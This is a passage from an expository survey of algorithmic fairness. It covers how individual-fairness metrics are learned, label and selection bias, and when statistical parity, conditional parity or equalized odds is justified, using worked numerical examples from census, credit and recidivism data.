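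The same algorithm can adjust another model's scores for a fixed list of people. Like SDB, it then needs neither the original training data nor retraining, but its guarantee covers only the people on the list.

People lose an individual guarantee. In a comparison of 100 pairs, all at distance zero, with τ = 0.02, the classifier could give both people the same score in 99 pairs, then give one person in the last pair the highest possible score and the other the lowest. At least 90 of the pairs must have scores within 0.2 of each other, but nobody can say in advance which pairs will be the exceptions. When a comparison mixes close and distant pairs, a classifier can also give the people in each distant pair similar scores and use those pairs' allowance for score differences on the close pairs.

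### Asking an arbiter who is closer

Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, tries to learn the metric from a human arbiter. The arbiter is a fair-minded person who knows the field and can recognise similarity without being able to define it. Few people can give consistent numerical distances, so Ilvento mostly asks the arbiter which of two people is more similar to a third.

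The method chooses one person, r, as a representative and works as follows:

1. Use the arbiter's answers to sort everyone by distance from r.
2. Ask for the numerical distances from r to the first and last people on the list.
3. If the two numbers differ by more than α, split the list in half and repeat step 2 on each half. Otherwise, give everyone on the list the first person's distance.
4. Estimate the distance between any x and y as |d(r, x) − d(r, y)|.

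By the triangle inequality, the last formula exceeds the true distance by at most a rounding error of α. Sorting N people takes on the order of N log N easy questions, and the number of numerical questions is on the order of 1/α or log N, whichever is larger. For the Census file, sorting would take roughly 760,000 easy questions, and α = 0.05 would require on the order of 20 numerical questions.

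Comparing people through a single representative can miss large differences between them. If r is an average applicant, a much stronger applicant and a much weaker one may both be 0.4 from r. The formula then puts them at distance zero, although they may be 0.8 apart. Ilvento therefore uses several representatives and keeps the largest estimate for each pair.

The general guarantee for randomly chosen representatives is loose. If many people have at least 4% of the population within 0.1 of them, about 155 representatives are enough for the theorem to apply with 95% probability. But the theorem guarantees preserving half of the true distance only for pairs at least 1.2 apart, and no distance in this model exceeds 1. Ilvento presents these results as evidence that the approach is possible, and expects methods suited to a particular metric to do better.

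Ilvento trains classifiers to predict whether a person the arbiter has never seen is within a given distance of each representative. This works only if the recorded attributes include what the arbiter noticed. If arbiters agree but no classifier can imitate them, Ilvento sees reason to doubt that software should make the decision.

The main results also assume a single arbiter or complete agreement among several. For small disagreements, Ilvento suggests using the smallest of the arbiters' distances, which errs on the side of equal treatment. Large disagreements call for discussion among the arbiters. The paper leaves open who should be an arbiter, and whether disadvantaged groups should choose some of them.

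*Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2020) presents methods that need even less information. They use either groups of people whom someone has judged comparable or yes-or-no answers about whether two people are comparable.

### Learning from complaints

A learner can also do without an explicit metric if an auditor points out its fairness violations. Gillen and colleagues proposed such a model in 2018, but they assumed that the auditor reports every violation and that the auditor's metric is a Mahalanobis distance, a form of straight-line distance that can weight attributes and allow for correlations between them. *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (Bechavod, Jung and Wu, 2020) removed both assumptions.

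In their model, a small batch of people arrives in each round, and the learner assigns each person a probability of a positive decision. If any two people's probabilities differ by more than the distance between those people plus a tolerance α, the auditor names one such pair. The learner then sees the correct labels and updates its classifier. The auditor never has to state a distance, and the auditor's standards may violate the triangle inequality or change between rounds.

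Bechavod and colleagues convert this task into ordinary online classification, so existing algorithms can solve it. Over T rounds, the number of rounds with a violation grows roughly like √T, so 100 times as many rounds produce only about 10 times as many violations. The number of extra errors, compared with the best fixed classifier that the auditor would never have objected to, also grows roughly like √T.

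If the people are drawn at random from a fixed population, the average of all the classifiers used is also approximately fair to new people. After T rounds, the share of pairs whose treatment differs by more than the allowed amount plus T^(−1/4) is at most of the order of T^(−1/4). The value of T^(−1/4) is 0.1 after 10,000 rounds and falls to 0.01 only after 100 million, far more than a human auditor could check.

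The auditor compares only people in the same batch. If few members of S apply, most batches will contain none, and the auditor will rarely make the comparisons between groups that matter most. The violations that occur during learning may also be decisions about real people.

Later papers allow for auditors who disagree. *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (2022) uses a panel of auditors who each report violations by their own standard, and *Monotone Individual Fairness* (2024) extends the approach to a broad family of rules for combining their reports.

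### Boosting with a metric learned from data

A metric can also be learned from data without anyone judging similarity. Vargo, Yurochkin and colleagues (2021), in *Individually Fair Gradient Boosting*, first fit linear models that predict protected attributes, such as sex and race, from the rest of the data. The metric then leaves out differences along the directions these models use, so two people who differ only in those directions are at distance zero.

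Gradient boosting adds decision trees one at a time, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Before each new tree, BuDRO, a method from Vargo and colleagues, searches for similar people on whom the current classifier performs unequally well. It can shift a training record's weight onto a similar person's attributes while keeping the record's label. It uses the shifts that maximize the classifier's loss, within a limit on the total squared distance moved. The next tree trains on the shifted weights, which pushes the classifier to perform equally well on similar people.

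The table compares the results of BuDRO and ordinary boosting, averaged over ten splits of the data. COMPAS is the Broward County rearrest data. Accuracy is balanced accuracy for the German and Census data and ordinary accuracy for COMPAS. The group gap is the larger of the between-group differences in true positive rate and true negative rate, in percentage points.

| Data and protected attribute | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, BuDRO | Group gap, ordinary | Group gap, BuDRO |
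|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, age | 72.3% | 71.5% | 31.0 | 18.5 |
| Census income, sex | 84.4% | 81.5% | 20.0 | 14.6 |
| Census income, race | 84.4% | 81.5% | 9.8 | 8.3 |
| COMPAS, sex | 67.7% | 65.2% | 22.3 | 12.4 |
| COMPAS, race | 67.7% | 65.2% | 25.8 | 14.5 |

The COMPAS gaps reported here are based on the assumption that two columns in the published table are swapped. As printed, the root-mean-square gap is larger than the maximum gap in every row, which is impossible.

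BuDRO narrowed every gap and lost between one and three points of accuracy. These gaps are in the rates that equalized odds compares, so the table doesn't show how close selection rates came to parity. Kamiran and Calders's reweighing narrowed both Census gaps more than BuDRO did, to 13.1 points for sex and 5.6 for race, though its balanced accuracy was only 78.4%.

The evidence on individual fairness is mixed. Vargo and colleagues changed people's recorded relationship status in the Census data, for example from husband to wife, and checked how often the prediction stayed the same. The rate was 94.2% with ordinary boosting and 94.4% with BuDRO, which is almost no improvement. When they changed sex and race instead, BuDRO raised the rate from 91.3% to 95.7%.

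This metric also builds in a strong assumption about what should count. If men in the data work longer hours than women, working hours help predict sex, so the metric discounts those hours whether or not they are relevant to the decision.

### How far do people agree?

Methods that rely on human judgement are harder to justify if the judges disagree. In *Elicited Adaptation*, Shah (2026) asked ten annotators to judge whether paired defendants from the COMPAS data were similar. There were 500 pairs of African-American defendants and 500 pairs of Caucasian defendants, and the profiles left out race.

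Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.549 for the first set and 0.512 for the second. If the annotators called half of the pairs similar, two of them would agree on about three pairs in four. That is well above chance, but far from the unanimity that Ilvento's main results assume.

Shah then asked 30 Black and 30 White respondents how large a difference in risk scores was acceptable between similar defendants. Each respondent judged 200 pairs of defendants of their own race. Kappa was lower, at 0.40 and 0.43, so two respondents on the same panel agreed about 71% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. By one measure, the median tolerance was 0.039 on the Black panel and 0.063 on the White panel. Tolerances varied so widely within the panels that Shah doesn't treat the difference between them as established.

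A decision-maker who doesn't know which standard of similarity is right, and wants to satisfy every candidate, may have to change scores much more than one who does know. Shah gives an example with five people whose scores are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, where similar people's scores may differ by at most 0.05. Under one standard, the only similar pairs are the first and second people and the third and fourth. Under another, they are the second and third and the fourth and fifth. Moving scores by 0.1 is enough to satisfy either standard alone, but satisfying both requires moving some scores by 0.4.

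Satisfying a tolerance for scores may also achieve little. One of Shah's trained models violated the panels' tolerances for 22% of similar pairs. Shrinking every score towards one half by a factor of ten removed all the observed violations but changed none of the yes-or-no decisions.

In *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025) checked a similarity function against people's judgments of fairness. They showed 234 people 14 pairs of Maryland defendants with very similar criminal histories, where a model had rated one defendant low-risk and the other high-risk. If the participants had accepted that the defendants were alike, they should have called the different ratings unfair. They called the ratings fair 54% of the time when they saw only criminal histories, and 54% to 58% of the time when they also saw race, sex or age.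 These averages don't show whether participants disagreed about the same pairs or mostly agreed that the ratings were fair for some pairs and unfair for others.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a similarity function should consider age and sex but ignore race. The ratings don't support that distinction, because the differences between the conditions were not statistically significant. The case for including age rests on legal arguments and on participants' written comments, many of which gave youth as a reason for a higher risk rating. Only 13 of the analysed comments mentioned race, and 21 mentioned sex.

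Language models could supply similarity judgements more easily. *Metric-Fair Prompting* (2025) prompts a model to treat similar items consistently. It measures similarity with a language model's embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The items are medical exam questions, so the results don't show whether a model can judge which loan applicants are alike.

### Does a learned metric bring parity?

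By the Earthmover theorem, individual fairness guarantees parity only if the metric places the two groups close together. Shah's annotators compared defendants only within each racial group, so their judgements don't determine how far apart the groups are. As Shah points out, a classifier could score everyone in one group 0 and everyone in another 1 without violating any comparison within a group. The parity gap would then be as large as possible.

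Ilvento's method tends to narrow the gap between groups because it underestimates distances. In the earlier lender example, the two types of applicant were 0.4 apart and the largest possible parity gap was 12 points. If the learned distance were 0.3, the gap could be at most 9 points. The lender's label error would rise from 21% to 24.5%, because it could not favour the better applicants as much.

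Metric multifairness can allow a larger gap than the true metric would. In the lender's example, a random member of S and a random member of T are of different types half the time, so their average distance is 0.2. If C contained only the comparison of S with T, the lender could accept everyone in S with probability 0.3 and everyone in T with probability 0.5, a gap of 20 points. Adding a comparison between the low types in the two groups would rule this out.

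The metric that Vargo and colleagues used is designed to bring the groups together by leaving out the directions that best separate them. A panel asked to compare people across groups might instead sincerely judge most of S to be unlike most of T. In that case, even if a learner recovered the panel's metric more accurately, there could still be a large parity gap.

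## When is parity worth its cost?

The errors that parity adds are counted against the recorded labels, so their importance depends on whether those labels are right. Fish and colleagues treat a difference between groups in the labels as bias. If they are right about a dataset, some of the decisions counted as added errors are correct. If the groups do differ, parity makes decisions actually less accurate, and anyone who still wants it needs a moral argument.

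### Errors that are really corrections

Suppose groups S and T each have 1,000 members, 400 of whom are qualified for a job. A hiring manager labels everyone in T correctly but marks a quarter of the qualified members of S as unqualified. The recorded base rates are then 30% in S and 40% in T.

A classifier that copies these labels has no label error, but it refuses 100 qualified people. To reach parity without refusing anyone else in T, it must accept 100 of the 700 people it refused in S. All 700 have negative labels, so accepting any 100 of them raises the label error to 5%, but the true error depends on which 100 it accepts.

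| Classifier | Selected in S | Selected in T | Label error | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the recorded labels | 300 | 400 | 0% | 5% |
| Promotes the 100 people the manager wronged | 400 | 400 | 5% | 0% |
| Promotes 100 people at random | 400 | 400 | 5% | 8.6% |
| Promotes 100 unqualified people | 400 | 400 | 5% | 10% |

Parity lowers the true error only if more than half of the people it promotes are qualified. The confidence score can help find qualified people if the manager overlooked qualified members of S at random. It doesn't help if, for example, S is women and the manager mainly overlooked mothers, because the score then ranks mothers too low.

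### Which gaps can label bias explain?

Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, work out which datasets can't have come from a world in which the groups had equal base rates. They imagine a fair world in which parity holds and a biased process that changes some labels. The chance that a label changes can depend only on the person's group and true label.

For each group, let b be the recorded base rate. Let M be the highest recorded chance of a positive label for any type of person in the group, and N the highest recorded chance of a negative label. If the true base rate was π in every group, then every group must satisfy

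1 − (1 − b)/N ≤ π ≤ b/M

The upper limit follows from k, the chance that a truly positive person keeps a positive label. If truly positive people are more likely than others to have positive labels, no type of person can have a recorded chance above k, so M is at most k. A share kπ of the group is truly positive and keeps the label, so the recorded base rate b is at least kπ, and therefore at least Mπ. The same argument for negative labels gives the lower limit.

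Favier and colleagues illustrate the test with two invented datasets in which the only attribute is a person's degree.

| Dataset and group | Positive labels, bachelor's | Positive labels, master's | Positive labels, doctorate | Recorded base rate | Possible true base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, men | 0% | 75% | 100% | 71% | 71% |
| First, women | 0% | 50% | 67% | 27% | 27% to 41% |
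| Second, men | 33% | 67% | 67% | 56% | 33% to 83% |
| Second, women | 33% | 33% | 67% | 44% | 17% to 67% |

In the first dataset, every man with a doctorate has a positive label and every man with only a bachelor's degree has a negative one. The biased process therefore can't have changed any man's label, and the men's true base rate must be 71%. The women's true rate can't exceed 41%, so label bias of this kind doesn't explain the gap. In the second dataset, the two groups' possible true rates overlap between 33% and 67%, so the groups could share any rate in that range. The test can rule out a fair origin but can't confirm one, and it doesn't show how many people deserved a positive label.

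The same inequality shows that the Census gap can't be due entirely to bias that hid high-earning women at random. Suppose it were, and that the men's labels were right and the women's true base rate was also 30.38%. Then no type of woman could have a recorded chance of high income above 0.1093/0.3038, or 0.36. But logistic regression is right about women more often than a classifier that answers no for every woman, which is possible only if some women have a recorded chance above one half. Bias concentrated on certain women could explain the whole gap, though the labels are incomes from a survey, which leaves less room for prejudice than a manager's verdict.

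### Mislabelled people and missing people

Data can also mislead because some people are missing from them. Favier and colleagues contrast this problem with label bias, which affected a widely used American health-care algorithm that predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their needs. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so at any given risk score Black patients were sicker. In the Netherlands, the tax administration looked for childcare benefit fraud with a model whose data relied heavily on tips from the public. If people reported foreigners more readily than Dutch citizens, the data contained too many foreign offenders, which would be selection bias, where the sample doesn't represent the population.

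In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) ask whether a fairness constraint can let a learner recover the most accurate classifier when the data on group S are biased. They assume that this classifier accepts the same share of groups S and T, and that its errors are evenly spread and equally common in both, so the groups have equal true base rates. The biased process either removes some records from S, at random among people with the same label, or randomly changes some positive labels in S to negative.

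Their main result concerns equal opportunity, a weaker version of equalized odds that requires only equal true positive rates. After random removal and random mislabelling, the members of S still recorded as positive are a representative sample of its truly positive members. The best classifier therefore accepts the same share of recorded positives in both groups, which satisfies equal opportunity.

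The constraint must also stop the learner from preferring a worse classifier. Let s be the share of people in S, e the best classifier's error rate and v the share of positive labels in S that turn negative. If mislabelling is the only problem, a learner with unlimited data recovers the best classifier when

(1 − s)(1 − 2e) + s[(1 − e)(1 − 2v) − e] > 0

For example, let s = 0.25, e = 0.1 and v = 0.6. Of the members of S whom the best classifier accepts, 90% are truly positive, but only 36% still have positive labels. An unconstrained learner would minimise label error by refusing everyone in S. Under equal opportunity, refusing everyone in S would also require refusing everyone in T with a positive label, which would add far too many errors. The left side of the inequality is 0.53, so the learner recovers the best classifier.

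Blum and Stangl write that parity fails under both kinds of bias. Their argument is sound for missing records. Suppose each group has 1,000 members, half of them qualified, and half of the qualified members of S are missing from the data. A perfect classifier accepts 250 of the remaining 750 members of S, or 33%, compared with 50% of T. The way to reach parity with the fewest errors is to accept 125 unqualified members of S. When applied to all of S, the classifier then accepts 625 of 1,000 people, so it favours S by 12.5 points.

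When wrong labels are the only bias, their claim seems mistaken. Changing a label doesn't change anybody's attributes, so the best classifier still accepts equal shares of the two groups on the biased data, which satisfies parity. Comparing its label error with that of other classifiers satisfying parity gives the same inequality as for equal opportunity. Favier and colleagues also conclude that parity can undo label bias if parity held in the fair world.

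The table shows which constraints can let a learner recover the best classifier in this model if S is small enough and the labels are not too noisy.

| Problem with the data on S | Parity | Equal opportunity | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some positive labels turned negative | Yes | Yes | No |
| Some positive records are missing | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both | No | Yes | No |

Equalized odds fails when some qualified people are wrongly labeled negative and all of them are in group S. Accepting them counts as false positives, which raises the false positive rate for S but not for the other group.

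Bias can even leave no gap between the groups' rates of positive labels. In an example that Blum and Stangl give for both problems at once, a quarter of each group is qualified. If S has 800 members, 200 are qualified and 600 are not. Two thirds of the unqualified are missing from the data, and half of the qualified have negative labels. The data then contain 400 members of S, of whom 100 have positive labels. The recorded base rate is 25%, exactly as in T, so the labels satisfy parity. Yet accepting only the 200 qualified people gives the same label error as refusing everyone in S, so minimising that error does not favour either choice.

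Equal opportunity looks like the better tool for recovering from biased data. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to any data distribution, provided that the most accurate classifier is fair and robust. But equal opportunity depends on the remaining positive labels being representative. If the manager mainly overlooked mothers, the recorded positives would include too few of them, and a classifier could satisfy equal opportunity while still refusing mothers.

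Parity can also work when people are missing from the data. Favier and colleagues explain a simulation by Wick and others, who generated fair data and then added bias. As selection bias increased, models that equalised rates on the biased data overshot and moved away from the fair result, but a model whose parity gap was measured on a separate, unbiased sample stayed accurate. That sample needed no labels, so a lender that suspects its records are unrepresentative could measure the gap on a random sample of the people it might serve.

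### When the groups really differ

Moritz Hardt, one of the computer scientists who proposed equalized odds, objected in 2016 that parity is too strong because it can rule out acting on even perfect predictions. If an advertiser knew exactly who would buy a product, he argued, showing the advertisement to those people would hardly be discrimination. But interests vary between groups, and parity would forbid this targeting where they do. Hardt also considered parity too weak, because it permits careless selection in one group.

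Foulds and Pan, in *Are Parity-Based Notions of AI Fairness Desirable?* (2020), reply to Hardt's claim that any paper adopting parity "as a general measure of fairness is fundamentally flawed." They defend parity only in some contexts, and Hardt had conceded that it was reasonable in some applications. The two sides disagree mainly about who has to justify their choice. Hardt expects anyone who imposes parity to justify it for the application at hand, while Foulds and Pan often expect those who would leave a disparity in place to justify doing so.

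Their main argument is that predicting differs from allocating. Whether an applicant will repay a loan is a question of fact, but even a perfect prediction doesn't settle who should get one. They repeat a metaphor President Lyndon Johnson used in 1965. In a hundred-yard race, one runner has shackled legs and has covered ten yards by the time the other has covered fifty. If the judges then remove the shackles and let the race continue, the runner who wore them is still forty yards behind. An accurate classifier would predict that the other runner will win, but that runner is ahead only because of the shackles.

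People can accept that groups differ in risk and still favour parity in insurance premiums because they think everyone should share the cost. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) notes that if one group has a lower average risk, charging customers according to their own risk gives that group lower average premiums, which violates parity. Under community rating, everyone pays the same premium. This satisfies parity and treats like cases alike, but it also treats different cases alike.

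Foulds and Pan give a more practical reply to Hardt's worry about accuracy. They agree that exact parity can greatly reduce accuracy, and suggest looking for the smallest disparity that keeps at least 95% of the original accuracy. On the Census data, SDB reaches near parity above this minimum for all three learners, while random relabelling falls below it for all three. With AdaBoost, for example, the minimum is 80.5%, and SDB has an accuracy of 81.8% and random relabelling 79.2%. But the minimum is useless when positive labels are rare. If only 4% of people have them, a classifier that rejects everyone is 96% accurate and so meets it.

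### Who should bear the burden of proof?

Often nobody knows whether a disparity is unjust. Foulds and Pan argue that if injustice is at least as likely as not, equalising the rates does less expected harm. The advantaged group has more resources to absorb the loss from wrongly removing a legitimate disparity than the disadvantaged group has to absorb the loss from wrongly leaving an unjust one. If harm to the disadvantaged group counts twice as much, equalising the rates is better whenever the probability of injustice exceeds one third.

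The argument is reasonable for favours such as interviews, where a wrong acceptance does the recipient little harm. It is weaker for loans. Souverain, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Implementing Fairness in AI Classification* that false positives expose the favoured group to a higher risk of default, so a mistaken intervention can harm the people it was meant to help.

Group averages also don't show who loses out within the advantaged group. Foulds and Pan report that some white working-class Americans complained about their position, comparing themselves to runners ten or twenty yards behind. If a classifier reaches parity partly by refusing more people in T, it refuses those near the cut-off, who may have had disadvantages of their own. Accepting more people in S avoids this only when the number of places isn't fixed.

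### Unequal chances in life

*On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2020) examines when a difference between groups justifies parity. It distinguishes people's potential at birth, the abilities they develop, and the evidence of those abilities that a decision-maker sees. Measurement bias distorts the evidence, while "life's bias" arises earlier, when schools, money or family circumstances turn equal potential into unequal ability.

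A lending example from Binns illustrates the difference between measurement bias and life's bias. If lenders allowed men to pay late but recorded the same delay by a woman as a missed payment, measurement bias would make women's credit histories understate their reliability. If life's bias meant that women really did repay less often, because they were more likely to be raising children alone, their histories would be accurate, and better data would not remove the gap.

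An older framework by Friedler and others recommends parity only when the groups have equal abilities and the measurements are biased. Hertweck and colleagues see no moral reason to limit parity to those cases. People choose neither how others measure them nor the circumstances of their childhood, so if it is unfair to lose a job because of biased measurement, it seems unfair to lose one because of an unjust childhood disadvantage. This suggests a broader rule that calls for parity if and only if the groups have equal potential and either measurement bias or unjust life circumstances ("life's bias") create a difference between them.

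The word "unjust" matters because people disagree about which differences need correcting. Luck egalitarians object to inequalities for which people are not responsible. They would correct more differences than John Rawls, who accepted some inequalities that come from natural talent if they benefit the worst off. Reading bedtime stories gives children an advantage, so a gap between groups can result if parents in one culture do it more often. Some philosophers don't consider that gap unjust. A decision-maker therefore needs a theory of justice as well as data to apply the rule.

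Hertweck and colleagues then use two counterexamples to argue that even this rule doesn't hold in general. Knowing whether past inequalities were just isn't enough to decide for or against parity. Cases from the other papers support this conclusion. An unjust income gap may be a poor reason to give people loans they can't repay. Parity can also be worthwhile even if nobody has established an injustice. Foulds and Pan studied a career recommendation system trained on social media data, which recommended computing and management more often to boys, and nursing and homemaking more often to girls. None of these careers is the "correct" label for a child, and equalising the recommendations reduced a harmful stereotype.

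### Conditional parity

Parity treats every difference in selection rates as a problem. Conditional parity allows differences that a legitimate factor explains. If E is that factor, the requirement is

Pr[h(x) = 1 | x outside S, E = e] = Pr[h(x) = 1 | x in S, E = e] for every value e

The standard example, which Foulds and Pan also use, is graduate admission to the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. The university admitted men at a higher rate than women overall, but more than half of its departments admitted women at a higher rate. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants.

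A simplified version has two departments. The first admits 60% of applicants and receives 800 applications from men and 200 from women. The second admits 20% and receives 200 from men and 800 from women. Each department admits men and women at the same rate, but the university as a whole admits 52% of men and 28% of women. To reach overall parity without changing anything else, the second department would have to admit 50% of women while still admitting 20% of men. Conditional parity, with department as the factor, requires no change.

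This is the best answer to the complaint that parity ignores legitimate explanations, but it makes the result depend on the choice of factor. Favier and colleagues describe two extremes. With no factor, the condition is ordinary parity. If the factor includes every attribute except group membership, the condition requires only that membership itself make no difference, so every group-blind classifier passes, including one that relies on close proxies for sex.

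The factor may also be a product of injustice. Using department as the factor at Berkeley does not address why women chose crowded departments or why the university gave those departments so few places. On the Census data, someone who thinks men's longer working hours justify part of the gap could require parity among people who work the same hours. Someone who thinks women work fewer paid hours because they do more unpaid work at home would reject that factor, even if the two people agreed on the data.

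### Why parity and equalized odds conflict

Equalized odds is a form of conditional parity in which the factor is the label itself. It suits someone who trusts the labels, but it can't hold together with parity for a useful classifier when base rates differ. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* proves this from the formula for a group's selection rate:

selection rate = b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR

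Here b is the base rate, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate. Under equalized odds, TPR and FPR are the same in both groups. Subtracting one group's selection rate from the other's gives

parity gap = (b_T − b_S) × (TPR − FPR)

The gap is zero only if the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. In the second case, qualified and unqualified people are equally likely to be accepted, so the classifier does no better than random selection.

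The paper's example is a bank with 8,000 mortgage applicants. A third of the 6,000 experienced workers and a tenth of the 2,000 young workers would repay on time. The table shows four possible classifiers, with the experienced workers' rate first in each cell.

| Classifier | True positive rates | False positive rates | Selection rates | Satisfies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% | Both |
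| B | 70% / 70% | 30% / 30% | 43% / 34% | Equalized odds |
| C | 70% / 70% | 10% / 26% | 30% / 30% | Parity |
| D | 45% / 80% | 30% / 30% | 35% / 35% | Parity |

Classifier A satisfies both conditions because it is a lottery. With classifier C, the bank selects 600 young workers, of whom only 140 would repay on time. If it gave young workers the same false positive rate as experienced ones, it would select 320 of them. The other 280 selections that parity requires are all false positives.

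How much false positives matter depends on how the bank uses the classifier's output. In the example, the bank uses it only to decide which applications to examine in detail, so a false positive takes up some staff time. If the bank lent automatically, 460 young people would get mortgages that they would not repay on time.

Allowing a small parity gap doesn't help much when base rates are far apart. On the Census data, if equalized odds held and the gap were at most five points, a high earner's chance of a positive prediction could exceed a low earner's by at most 5/19.45, or about 26 percentage points.

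A user who asks for parity may get equalized odds instead without noticing. Souverain and colleagues built FairDream, a tool meant to equalize selection rates between age groups in the Census data. During training, it gave more weight to errors about the younger group, whichever label those people had. This trained the classifier to be more accurate about young people rather than to select more of them. The resulting error rates were nearly equal, with true positive rates of 89% for people aged 17 to 29 and 88% for those aged 29 to 37, and false positive rates of 3% and 4%. But the classifier selected 16% of the younger group and 59% of the older one. These selection rates fit the formula, but they are doubtful because the published tables count more high earners in both age groups than the paper finds in the entire file.

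Souverain and colleagues defend this outcome partly by comparing it with GridSearch, a method meant to produce parity between men and women, which predicted a high income for every woman. That comparison exaggerates how much error parity adds. With separate cut-offs for men and women, a classifier can come close to parity on the same data while adding three or four points of error.

### What a decision-maker needs to know about the labels

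Souverain and colleagues propose choosing between parity and equalized odds according to the kind of label. If the label records a fact, such as whether someone earns more than $50,000, they prefer equalized odds. If it is a judgement, such as the "good risk" label in the German credit data, a hidden bias may have influenced it, and parity becomes easier to defend. Foulds and Pan describe an extreme example of biased judgement at St George's medical school in London. Around 1980, the school developed a program to screen applicants and adjusted it until its scores had a correlation of more than 90% with the selection panel's. The program also copied the panel's bias against women and ethnic minorities.

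The distinction between fact and judgement is helpful but incomplete. The health-care algorithm predicted costs, which are facts, but it was biased because the decision was supposed to depend on need. A decision-maker has to ask whether the label was recorded accurately and whether it measures what the decision is about. A label can pass both tests and still reflect an unjust history. Whether to require parity then depends on whether this decision is a good place to make up for that history.

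Foulds and Pan add that parity is a natural candidate when people are harmed mainly by missing out on something good, but that equalized odds or equal opportunity fits better when the harm comes mainly from mistakes, such as giving a borrower an unaffordable loan. If a decision-maker can't accept any loss of accuracy, they suggest requiring only that the classifier not widen the gap already in the labels. On the Census data, this would require almost no change to logistic regression, whose gap is barely wider than the one in the labels.

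Some of the missing facts are easy to find. In the example with the hiring manager, the company could ask a panel it trusts to reassess a random 200 of the 700 members of S with negative labels, without showing the panel the old verdicts. The panel should find about 29 qualified people, which would put the true base rate in S at about 40% instead of the recorded 30%, with a margin of error of roughly three points. If the company did the same in T and found nobody, it would have good evidence that the gap came from the manager. It could also check whether the 29 were mostly mothers, in which case a lower cut-off on the old score would promote many of the wrong women.
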